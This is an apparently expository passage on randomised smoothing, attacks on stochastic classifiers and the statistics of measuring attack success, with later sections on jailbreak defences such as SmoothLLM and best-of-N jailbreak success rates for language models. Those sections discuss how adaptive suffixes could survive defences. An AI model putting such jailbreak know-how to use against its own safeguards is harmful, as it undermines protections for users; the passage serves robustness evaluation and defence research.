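All these results depend on knowing which perturbations fool which members, and nobody can compute that exactly for deep networks. Adding Gaussian noise to the input allows a certificate that works for any network.

Suppose a classifier adds noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 to each pixel value in a picture x, and labels the result correctly on 90% of draws. An attacker then adds a perturbation δ of ℓ2 length 0.5 to x. The noisy pictures that the network labels correctly form a region of unknown shape, which contains 90% of the noisy copies of x. The certificate depends on the smallest share of noisy copies of x + δ that could fall inside the same region.

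For any noisy picture z, the density around x + δ divided by the density around x is

exp( ( δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2 ) / σ² )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst region for the defender consists of the pictures with the lowest ratios, which are all those up to some distance c in that direction. Any other region that holds 90% of the original noise holds at least as much of the shifted noise. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

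Writing Φ for the normal distribution function, the region holds 90% of the original noise if Φ(c/σ) = 0.9, so c = 1.28σ. Moving the centre by 0.5, which is one σ, leaves Φ(1.28 − 1) = Φ(0.28), or about 0.61. In general, if the clean probability is p and the budget is ε,

probability of the correct label ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

No attack within this budget can raise the error of a single draw above 0.39. A linear classifier's error can reach exactly 0.39, so proving a tighter limit requires more information about the network.

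Pinot and colleagues gave a simpler bound in 2021. The probability of any answer can change by at most the total variation distance between the two noise distributions, which is 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. In the example this is 0.38, which guarantees a probability of only 0.52. The bound is looser because the maximum change is the same whatever the clean probability, and it is exact only when that probability is 0.69. However, it applies to the average over all pictures without separate measurements on each. They reported networks with over 82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and guaranteed accuracy of 45% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

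These certificates become weak at the budgets that most attacks use. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.5 and a clean probability of 0.9, the guaranteed probability drops to 0.014.

### The certified radius of a vote

In randomised smoothing, the classifier returns the label that wins a vote over the noise. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter derived the exact certificate for it in 2019. If the correct label has probability at least p₁ and every other label at most p₂, a shift of length r can lower the first to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) and raise the second to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ). The correct label still wins as long as

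r < (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A vote over unlimited draws is always right at any smaller distance, although a single draw may be right only half the time at a distance of 0.64.

In practice, a vote uses a limited number of draws, so it can still be wrong by chance near the edge of the radius. At a distance of 0.5, each draw is right with probability at least 0.61, and a vote over 101 draws between two labels is right about 99% of the time.

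The certifier cannot compute p₁ exactly, so it estimates it from noisy copies of the picture. If 90 of 100 copies get the correct label, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit at 95% confidence is 0.836. The other labels together then have at most 0.164, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.49. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the correct label, the radius is 0.636. The certifier should use a separate batch to choose which label to certify, so that a chance excess of one label does not both select that label and inflate its estimated probability.

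The confidence level describes the sampling procedure. If each certificate has up to a 5% chance of resting on an estimate that is too high, the expected number of such certificates among 500 is at most 25. If the chance is up to 0.1%, the expected number is at most 0.5.

Sampling also limits how large a radius anyone can prove. If all 100,000 copies get the correct label, the lower limit on that label's probability is 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. More noise raises this maximum but makes the network less accurate on each copy. Certifying the length of 1.74 with σ = 0.5 would require at least 99.975% of copies to get the correct label.

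### Attacking a smoothed classifier

Hadi Salman and colleagues designed an attack for smoothed classifiers in 2019. It runs PGD on the loss of the prediction averaged over Gaussian noise vectors. This only approximates an attack on the vote, because it averages confidences, while the certificate is based on label counts.

If the certificate is valid, no attack can change the ideal vote inside the certified radius. If an attack succeeds there, the certificate was one of the few that fail by chance, the deployed vote used too few draws, or the code has a fault. A successful attack outside the radius gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest wrong answer, and the certificate gives a lower bound. If the certified radius is 0.64 and the shortest perturbation found has length 1.1, that distance is between the two.

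Salman and colleagues also trained networks on the adversarial examples their attack found, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A weak attack would have made this training less useful, but it could not have made the certificates wrong, because they are computed after training from fresh noise. BARRE's reported accuracy, however, could be wrong if the attack used to measure it was weak.

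### Certificates for predictors that are already random

As with certified black-box attacks, the Gaussian argument still works if the network is stochastic. The guarantee then covers the average over both the Gaussian noise and the network's own randomness.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) applies randomised smoothing to models that predict quantities such as a car's path. At a junction, another car may turn left now or wait. Ordinary smoothing averages the predicted paths and can return one in between that no driver would take. The paper's method sorts the predictions into clusters. Within each cluster, it discards a fraction α of the values at each extreme and averages the rest. It then picks a cluster at random, with a probability proportional to its size.

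The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the prediction falls inside chosen boxes, one in each cluster of interest, after any perturbation of ℓ2 length up to r. It assumes Gaussian noise and requires bounds on how often unperturbed predictions fall in each cluster and box. When those bounds are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with the confidence of the estimates.

The guarantee depends heavily on how much is trimmed. Suppose a cluster holds 60% of the predictions and its box holds 57%, so 95% of the cluster lies in the box. For a perturbation of a quarter of σ, the same Gaussian formula allows the cluster to grow to 69% and the box to shrink to 47%, which could leave as little as 68% of the cluster inside. The trimmed average is certain to stay in the box if the fraction of the cluster outside it is at most α, the fraction trimmed at each end. Trimming 10%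 at each end is therefore far too little for a useful guarantee, while trimming 40% is usually enough.

In tests on a driving-simulator dataset, the clustered method's predictions were on average 27% closer to the true distribution of paths than those of the earlier trimmed method. A drone controller had 90% fewer collisions with the clustered method than with the best existing smoothing. These figures measure prediction quality, not the certificate.

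In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, an overlapping team (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) had already attacked smoothed path predictors in experiments. They averaged 20 noisy predictions and let the attacker shift a car's recorded path by up to a metre. The results depended heavily on the model and on where the noise was added. For one model on data from German roundabouts, a shift of up to 0.25 metres raised the average error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Training and predicting with noise on the car's controls reduced the error under attack to 0.49 metres, but raised the error without an attack from 0.12 to 0.38 metres. For another model on the same data, adding noise to the positions at prediction time raised the error without an attack from 0.54 to 1.50 metres, more than the undefended model's 0.66 metres under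 attack.

### A certificate for language models

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, so certificates for language models need other assumptions. SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give answers it should refuse. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fraction of the characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses are jailbroken. The original certificate assumed that an adversarial suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed.

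Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this does not hold on two models with seven billion parameters, Llama2 and Vicuna. The success rate of attacks declined gradually as more characters changed. They assume instead that a suffix works with probability at most ε after at least k changes, where ε is now a probability and not a perturbation budget. The chance that one copy is safe is then at least

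(1 − ε) · P( at least k suffix characters change )

In one example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the adversarial suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. The example assumes that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε = 0.05 once at least k = 6 suffix characters change. That many change with probability 0.978, so each copy is safe with probability at least 0.929. A majority vote is then safe with probability at least 0.986 over three copies and above 0.9999 over ten.

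The calculation requires ε to hold for the particular suffix in the prompt, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from average success rates over many prompts. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix works on 5% of copies, or that 5% of suffixes work on all copies. In the second case, the vote would never stop those suffixes, so the defence would succeed 95% of the time however many copies it used. The curve they fitted for one attack on Llama2 levels off at 1.3% instead of falling to zero, which would be consistent with a small group of such suffixes.

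The estimate also comes from two existing attacks, GCG and PAIR, and the threat model excludes an attacker who adapts the suffix to the random changes. Such an attacker could search for suffixes that survive these changes, much as attackers use EOT to search for perturbations that survive random transformations. The Gaussian certificate would still hold, because it limits only the size of the perturbation. The SmoothLLM certificate would hold only if the new suffixes also met the assumption.

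## Measuring an attack's success, and attackers who try many times

An evaluator who cannot run every possible draw has to estimate a perturbation's error probability from a sample:

1. Finish the attack and fix the perturbation.
2. Run the classifier on the altered picture n times, with new random draws. If the defender answers by a vote, each run is one complete vote.
3. Count the wrong answers.
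4. Report the share of wrong answers with a confidence bound.

Suppose the classifier mislabels the altered picture 700 times out of 1,000. The evaluator wants to show that the true error probability e is at least some value, so a one-sided bound is enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence,

e ≥ 0.7 − √( ln 20 / (2 × 1,000) ) ≈ 0.66

The Clopper–Pearson limit is a little higher, at about 0.675, because it uses the exact distribution of the count. Hoeffding's inequality is looser but also works for averages of confidence scores between 0 and 1.

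### Choosing the best of several perturbations

An attack with several restarts produces several perturbations, and the evaluator usually keeps the one that causes the most errors. This favours perturbations whose measured error rate was high by chance. If 20 perturbations all have a true error probability of 0.5 and the evaluator tests each on a separate set of 100 draws, the highest measured error rate will typically be about 0.59.

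The union bound corrects for this. The chance that at least one of 20 bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances, so each may be wrong with probability 0.05/20. That changes ln 20 in the formula to ln 400, and the lower bound for a winner with 700 errors in 1,000 draws falls from 0.66 to about 0.65. Even with 1,000 candidates, it would be 0.63. The correction is valid when all the candidates share the same test draws, provided the evaluator fixed the list of candidates before making those draws. Alternatively, the evaluator can retest the winner on 1,000 new draws and use the ordinary bound.

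Neither bound is valid on the draws that the attack used to optimise the perturbation. The attack fits the perturbation to those draws, and the perturbations it tries along the way also depend on them, so they are not a list fixed in advance. With untrained random networks, for example, a perturbation can fool all 100 draws used to compute it and still fool a new draw only half the time. An evaluator can accidentally test on the attack's draws by starting the attack and the test from the same random seed.

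Robust accuracy is an average over pictures, so its sampling error comes from the choice of pictures as well as the draws. With n pictures and k draws for each, the variance of the measured average is

Var(e) / n + average of e(1 − e) / (nk)

More draws reduce only the second term. If 500 pictures all have an error probability of 0.5, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with one draw each and 0.2 with 100. If half the pictures always fail and the rest never do, the standard error stays at 2.2 points however many draws the evaluator makes. Sitawarin and colleagues report margins with their results, such as 29.91% ± 0.35 for a random-transformation defence on CIFAR-10.

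### Attackers who try many times

If a randomised network misclassifies a picture with probability 0.02, an attacker with one try will probably fail. Over 100 independent attempts with the same picture, however, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

A vote does not remove this risk. Suppose there are two possible labels and a single draw mislabels a picture 40% of the time. A vote over 101 draws is then wrong about 2% of the time, so an attacker who can request 100 separate votes will probably get a wrong one. The published version of randomised smoothing can decline to answer when a vote is close, which would prevent many of these errors.

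As with robust accuracy, an average can hide how much repeated attempts help. In each row of this table the average error probability is 0.5:

| Error probabilities of the pictures | At least one error in ten attempts | Errors in all ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for half, 1 for the other half | 50% | 50% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 for every picture | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The measure in the middle column suits an attacker who needs only one success. *The Great Pretender*, a 2026 paper on language models, uses the measure in the last column, which is the average of pᵏ, where p is the probability that each of k attempts succeeds. The paper treats a high value as evidence that an attack works reliably.

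Putting the average error into the formula for repeated attempts overstates the attacker's success unless every picture has the same error probability. With an average of 0.02, the formula predicts that 87% of pictures will fail at least once in 100 attempts, but the true share is only 2% if 2% of the pictures always fail and the rest never do. Evaluators therefore need several draws for each picture and should apply the formula to each picture separately.

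If c of n test draws are wrong, the chance that N of them picked at random include no error is

C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. This is an unbiased estimate of the chance that N new attempts all fail, as long as N is no larger than n. With 5 errors in 100 draws, it puts the chance of at least one error in ten attempts at 42%. Using 0.05 directly in the usual formula gives 40%, which is slightly too low on average.

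### Random and fixed seeds

Lucas and colleagues call the advantage of repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. An attacker needs only the labels to exploit it. Lucas and colleagues argue that a defender can remove this advantage by fixing the random seed, so that every prediction for a given picture uses the same noise.

They tested this with randomised smoothing on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, shuffled the answers into groups and took a vote in each group. The share of wrong votes gave the image's error probability. The fixed-seed version used the result of a single vote for every attempt. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed version for every group size they tested, including the 100 copies used in the original smoothing work.

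Lucas and colleagues state that the fixed version is at least as accurate as the random one on every input, but this is true only on average over seeds. Suppose 90% of draws label a picture of a penguin correctly. One seed in ten makes the fixed classifier wrong on this picture every time, whereas the random classifier has a 35% chance of labelling it correctly ten times in a row. The comparison also leaves out attackers who submit a different altered picture on each attempt, which can still help them against a fixed seed.

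Researchers tested whether randomness protects against white-box attacks by making fixed-seed versions of three randomised defences and attacking both the original and fixed-seed versions with PGD on CIFAR-10.

For randomised smoothing, the two versions had about the same accuracy once each vote used around five noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from combining several answers near the original picture rather than from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise. However, fixing the seed removes the certificate, since an attacker who knows the noise can optimise against those copies.

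The second defence adds noise to a picture and then adjusts it with an energy-based model, which scores how plausible a picture is. The attacks were compared at four perturbation sizes, with one, two and five parallel copies of the process. The random and fixed versions gave nearly identical results.

For DiffPure, the diffusion defence, the number of seeds mattered:

| Noise patterns | Robust accuracy |
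|---|---|
| One fixed seed | 67% |
| Two seeds, used in turn | 83% |
| Original random version | 88% |

Three seeds were enough for DiffPure to match the accuracy of its random version. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of the protection comes from the denoising, because one fixed seed preserves 76% of the original accuracy. However, these figures come from a version of PGD in AutoAttack, and later attacks with better gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to below 50%.

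The result for three seeds suggests that the attack was weak. A classifier that alternates between three known noise patterns is a three-member ensemble, so an attacker can average the exact gradient over all three. An attack that does no better against this ensemble than against unlimited noise is probably not using that information. The "deterministic" version may also have been partly random. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but the denoising steps also add noise, which the seed may not have controlled.

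They recommend that designers avoid randomness where possible and publish a fixed-seed version of any random defence. The three tests support the second recommendation better than the first. In the matching-pennies example, choosing randomly between two classifiers protects against a single attempt, because always using the same one raises the attacker's success rate from 50% to 100%. But over ten attempts, the attacker succeeds against the randomly chosen classifiers 99.9% of the time.

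### Searching a grid

A fixed seed also makes it possible to look for adversarial examples without gradients. Lucas and colleagues proposed a search that takes a slice of one to six dimensions through the space of pictures, centred on the original picture. It places a grid over the part of the slice within the perturbation budget and classifies every grid point. With nine positions along each of six axes, the grid has up to 531,441 points. A deterministic classifier needs one prediction per point, while a stochastic classifier tested on 1,000 draws per point would need over 500 million predictions in total.

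The grid can miss small regions between its points, so they also tried an equal number of random points. They then ran PGD inside the same slice. If the grid finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, the gradients are probably misleading PGD.

They demonstrated the method on k-winners-take-all, a deterministic defence that keeps only the k largest activations in each layer. Earlier work had already shown that its gradients are unreliable. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5. The table gives the share of vulnerable pictures that each method found, out of all those found by any method:

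| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

On the undefended network, ten runs of PGD found every vulnerable picture. On the defended one, PGD still missed some after 20 runs, and in the six-dimensional slices it found 83% of the vulnerable pictures that the grid search found. The grid search can show that a gradient attack is failing, but it cannot certify a defence, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers and a six-dimensional slice leaves out almost all the possible perturbations.

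### Language models sampled many times

Language models usually choose each word at random, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer on one run and an unsafe one on the next. Evaluators increasingly estimate the probability that a prompt produces an unsafe answer, which is much like e for a picture.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each prompt 100 times at several temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and setting it to 0 is meant to remove the randomness. The average failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater reports that models which look similar with three or fewer samples per prompt can differ considerably when each prompt is sampled more often.

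A small sample hides failures on individual prompts, although it does not bias the average failure rate. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, three samples contain no failure in 86% of tests, while 100 samples contain none in fewer than 1%. Broadwater compared four models using 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0 but 20 at 0.8, reasoning that failures appear sooner when answers vary more. At a 5% failure rate, 20 samples would still contain no failure 36% of the time.

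Comparing two attacks fairly requires the same number of samples for each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack, based on the best of 392 answers to each prompt, and 31% for another, based on a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers, so the two figures are weak evidence of which attack is better.

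They then sampled 49 answers to each of 100 prompts under various settings. The average chance that a single answer failed stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one failure rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of failure to a small one. For example, if a prompt's failure probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05, its chance of at least one failure in 49 answers rises from 5% to 92%. The average can stay the same if the failure probabilities of other prompts fall.

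An image classifier's answer is wrong if it differs from the true label, but deciding whether a text is unsafe takes a judge, often another model. If the true failure rate is r, the expected measured rate is

(share of failures detected) × r + (share of safe answers flagged) × (1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. Repeated sampling makes false alarms much more damaging. If a judge independently flags 1% of safe answers, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 answers to a prompt, even when all of them are safe.

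Testing thousands of answers to every prompt is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from a smaller sample. They assume that the success probabilities of different prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. For large N, the share of prompts with at least one success in N attempts is then about

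1 − ( Γ(a + b) / Γ(b) ) · N⁻ᵃ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small a means that many prompts have success probabilities close to zero, so the share grows slowly. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, which the paper uses in a simulation, the average probability is 9%:

| Attempts | Beta distribution | Every prompt at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
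| 100 | 74% | more than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | more than 99.9% |

An attack with a lower success rate on one attempt can overtake another over repeated attempts if its success probabilities are spread differently, as happened by the fifteenth attempt in one of the paper's tests. The most accurate version of the method measures the share after n attempts and uses the formula only to extend it to N. With 100 samples per prompt, its average error in predicting the result of 1,000 attempts was 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction. The error for a simple baseline was 12.04 points.

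The same calculation would work for a stochastic image classifier, with error probabilities in place of success probabilities. It assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which implies that every input eventually fails. An input with no errors in 100 draws could have an error probability of zero or of nearly 3%, in which case at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues checked how well the Beta distribution fitted their data, but warn that the fitted values apply only to the prompts and system tested.

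### Checks that reveal a weak attack

None of these statistics can correct for a weak perturbation, so an evaluator should also test the attack itself. The simplest check is to increase the number of draws per step and the number of steps, separately, until robust accuracy stops falling. If it is still falling when the compute budget runs out, the last figure overstates the network's robustness. If it levels off, that is only weak evidence that the attack is strong enough, because the gradient may be biased.

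Larger budgets are useful for testing an attack because we sometimes know how well the best attack must do. Every perturbation allowed by a small budget is also allowed by a larger one, so the best attack can never become weaker as ε grows. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. On a test set with ten equally common classes, no classifier, random or not, can average more than 10% accuracy on these grey pictures. If an attack leaves 40% accuracy at this budget, it has failed to find perturbations that would lower accuracy to 10% or less.

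Fixing the random seed and giving it to the attacker tests whether noisy gradients are why an attack fails. If accuracy stays high, noise is not the cause, and the gradient may be useless for some other reason. If accuracy falls sharply with a fixed seed but not with random draws, either the randomness protects the classifier or the attack uses too few draws. Using more draws can help distinguish between these two explanations.

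Comparing different types of attack can also show when one has failed. PGD should not do worse than a single gradient step, and neither should do worse than random changes of the same size, as happened in the disputed tests of Bayesian networks. Attacks that use only scores or labels can reveal bad gradients, although the classifier's randomness weakens these attacks too. A grid search on a version of the classifier with a fixed seed avoids that problem. For each picture, the evaluator can keep the strongest perturbation from any attack and measure it again on new draws of the classifier's randomness.

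The last check is that every perturbation stays within the budget. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) attacked a defence whose randomness and averaging hid its gradients. They lowered its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first version of their report had incorrect results because a bug made the perturbations ten times too large.

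### Why AutoAttack can overstate the accuracy of random defences

Standard software can fail some of these checks when the classifier is random. AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD with different losses, then FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation, and then the Square attack. Each attack runs only on pictures where the earlier ones failed to fool the classifier. On a deterministic classifier, this saves time without making the result less reliable, because one wrong answer proves that a perturbation works.

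A stochastic classifier can misclassify a picture by chance, which can make AutoAttack stop too early. Suppose an early attack finds a perturbation with an error probability of 0.2, and the classifier happens to misclassify the perturbed picture when AutoAttack checks it. AutoAttack then saves that picture and stops attacking it, although a later attack might have found a perturbation with an error probability of 0.9. On new random draws, the classifier labels the saved picture correctly 80% of the time. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend maximising the expected loss instead of keeping a picture that the classifier has misclassified once.

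AutoAttack has a mode for random classifiers that averages gradients over 20 draws, but it selects pictures in the same way. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* attributes the surprisingly high accuracies of diffusion defences under AutoAttack to this selection. The paper's corrections to the selection rule, published as *AutoAttackFix*, brought the results close to those of ordinary PGD with 20 steps and ten draws per step.

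### The dispute over stochastic winner-takes-all networks

Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, proposed a network whose neurons compete in small blocks. In each block, the network picks one winner at random, and neurons with larger values are more likely to be picked. The winner passes on its value and the others output zero.

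Later that year, Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, combined this design with adversarial training. They reported 82.60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, almost 17 points above the best competing result they listed. Each prediction used a single draw. They also tested the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack with gradients averaged over 20 draws:

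| Relative width of the network | Clean accuracy | All of AutoAttack, no averaging | Stronger PGD attack, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.00% | 74.71% | 76.15% |
| 5 | 91.88% | 81.22% | 77.65% |
| 10 | 92.26% | 82.60% | 79.00% |

On the two wider networks, a single attack with averaging was stronger than all four attacks without it, so the headline figures were already too high. Panousis and colleagues nevertheless call the fall in accuracy from averaging negligible and take it as support for the defence. The obvious next test would have been 100 draws or more. The winners' probabilities also depend on the picture, as in activation pruning, so a gradient computed with the winners held fixed would miss part of a perturbation's effect.

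According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the team behind the robustness benchmark RobustBench disputed the defence in a public GitHub discussion. The team found that a simple adaptation of AutoAttack was enough to show that the classifier was not robust. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) still presented the 82.60% figure as state of the art.

### RobustBench's rule against randomness

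*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and under any stronger attack that others report. It admits only classifiers whose answer to a given picture is fully deterministic. It also excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero and those that run an optimisation procedure for each prediction.

They give several reasons for the rule on randomness. Random gradients make standard attacks much weaker, and averaging gradients over draws is often effective but not always sufficient. Robust accuracy also means something different when the same picture can get different labels. They accept that randomness can improve robustness and that the rule may bias the leaderboard, but they consider the reliability of the listed accuracies more important. They promise to lift the restriction if someone develops a reliable standard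 test for random defences.

RobustBench was still the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). RobustBench's description of its rules, published with its code, repeats the objection that random defences often only make gradient attacks harder. It makes an exception for defences with concrete provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing.
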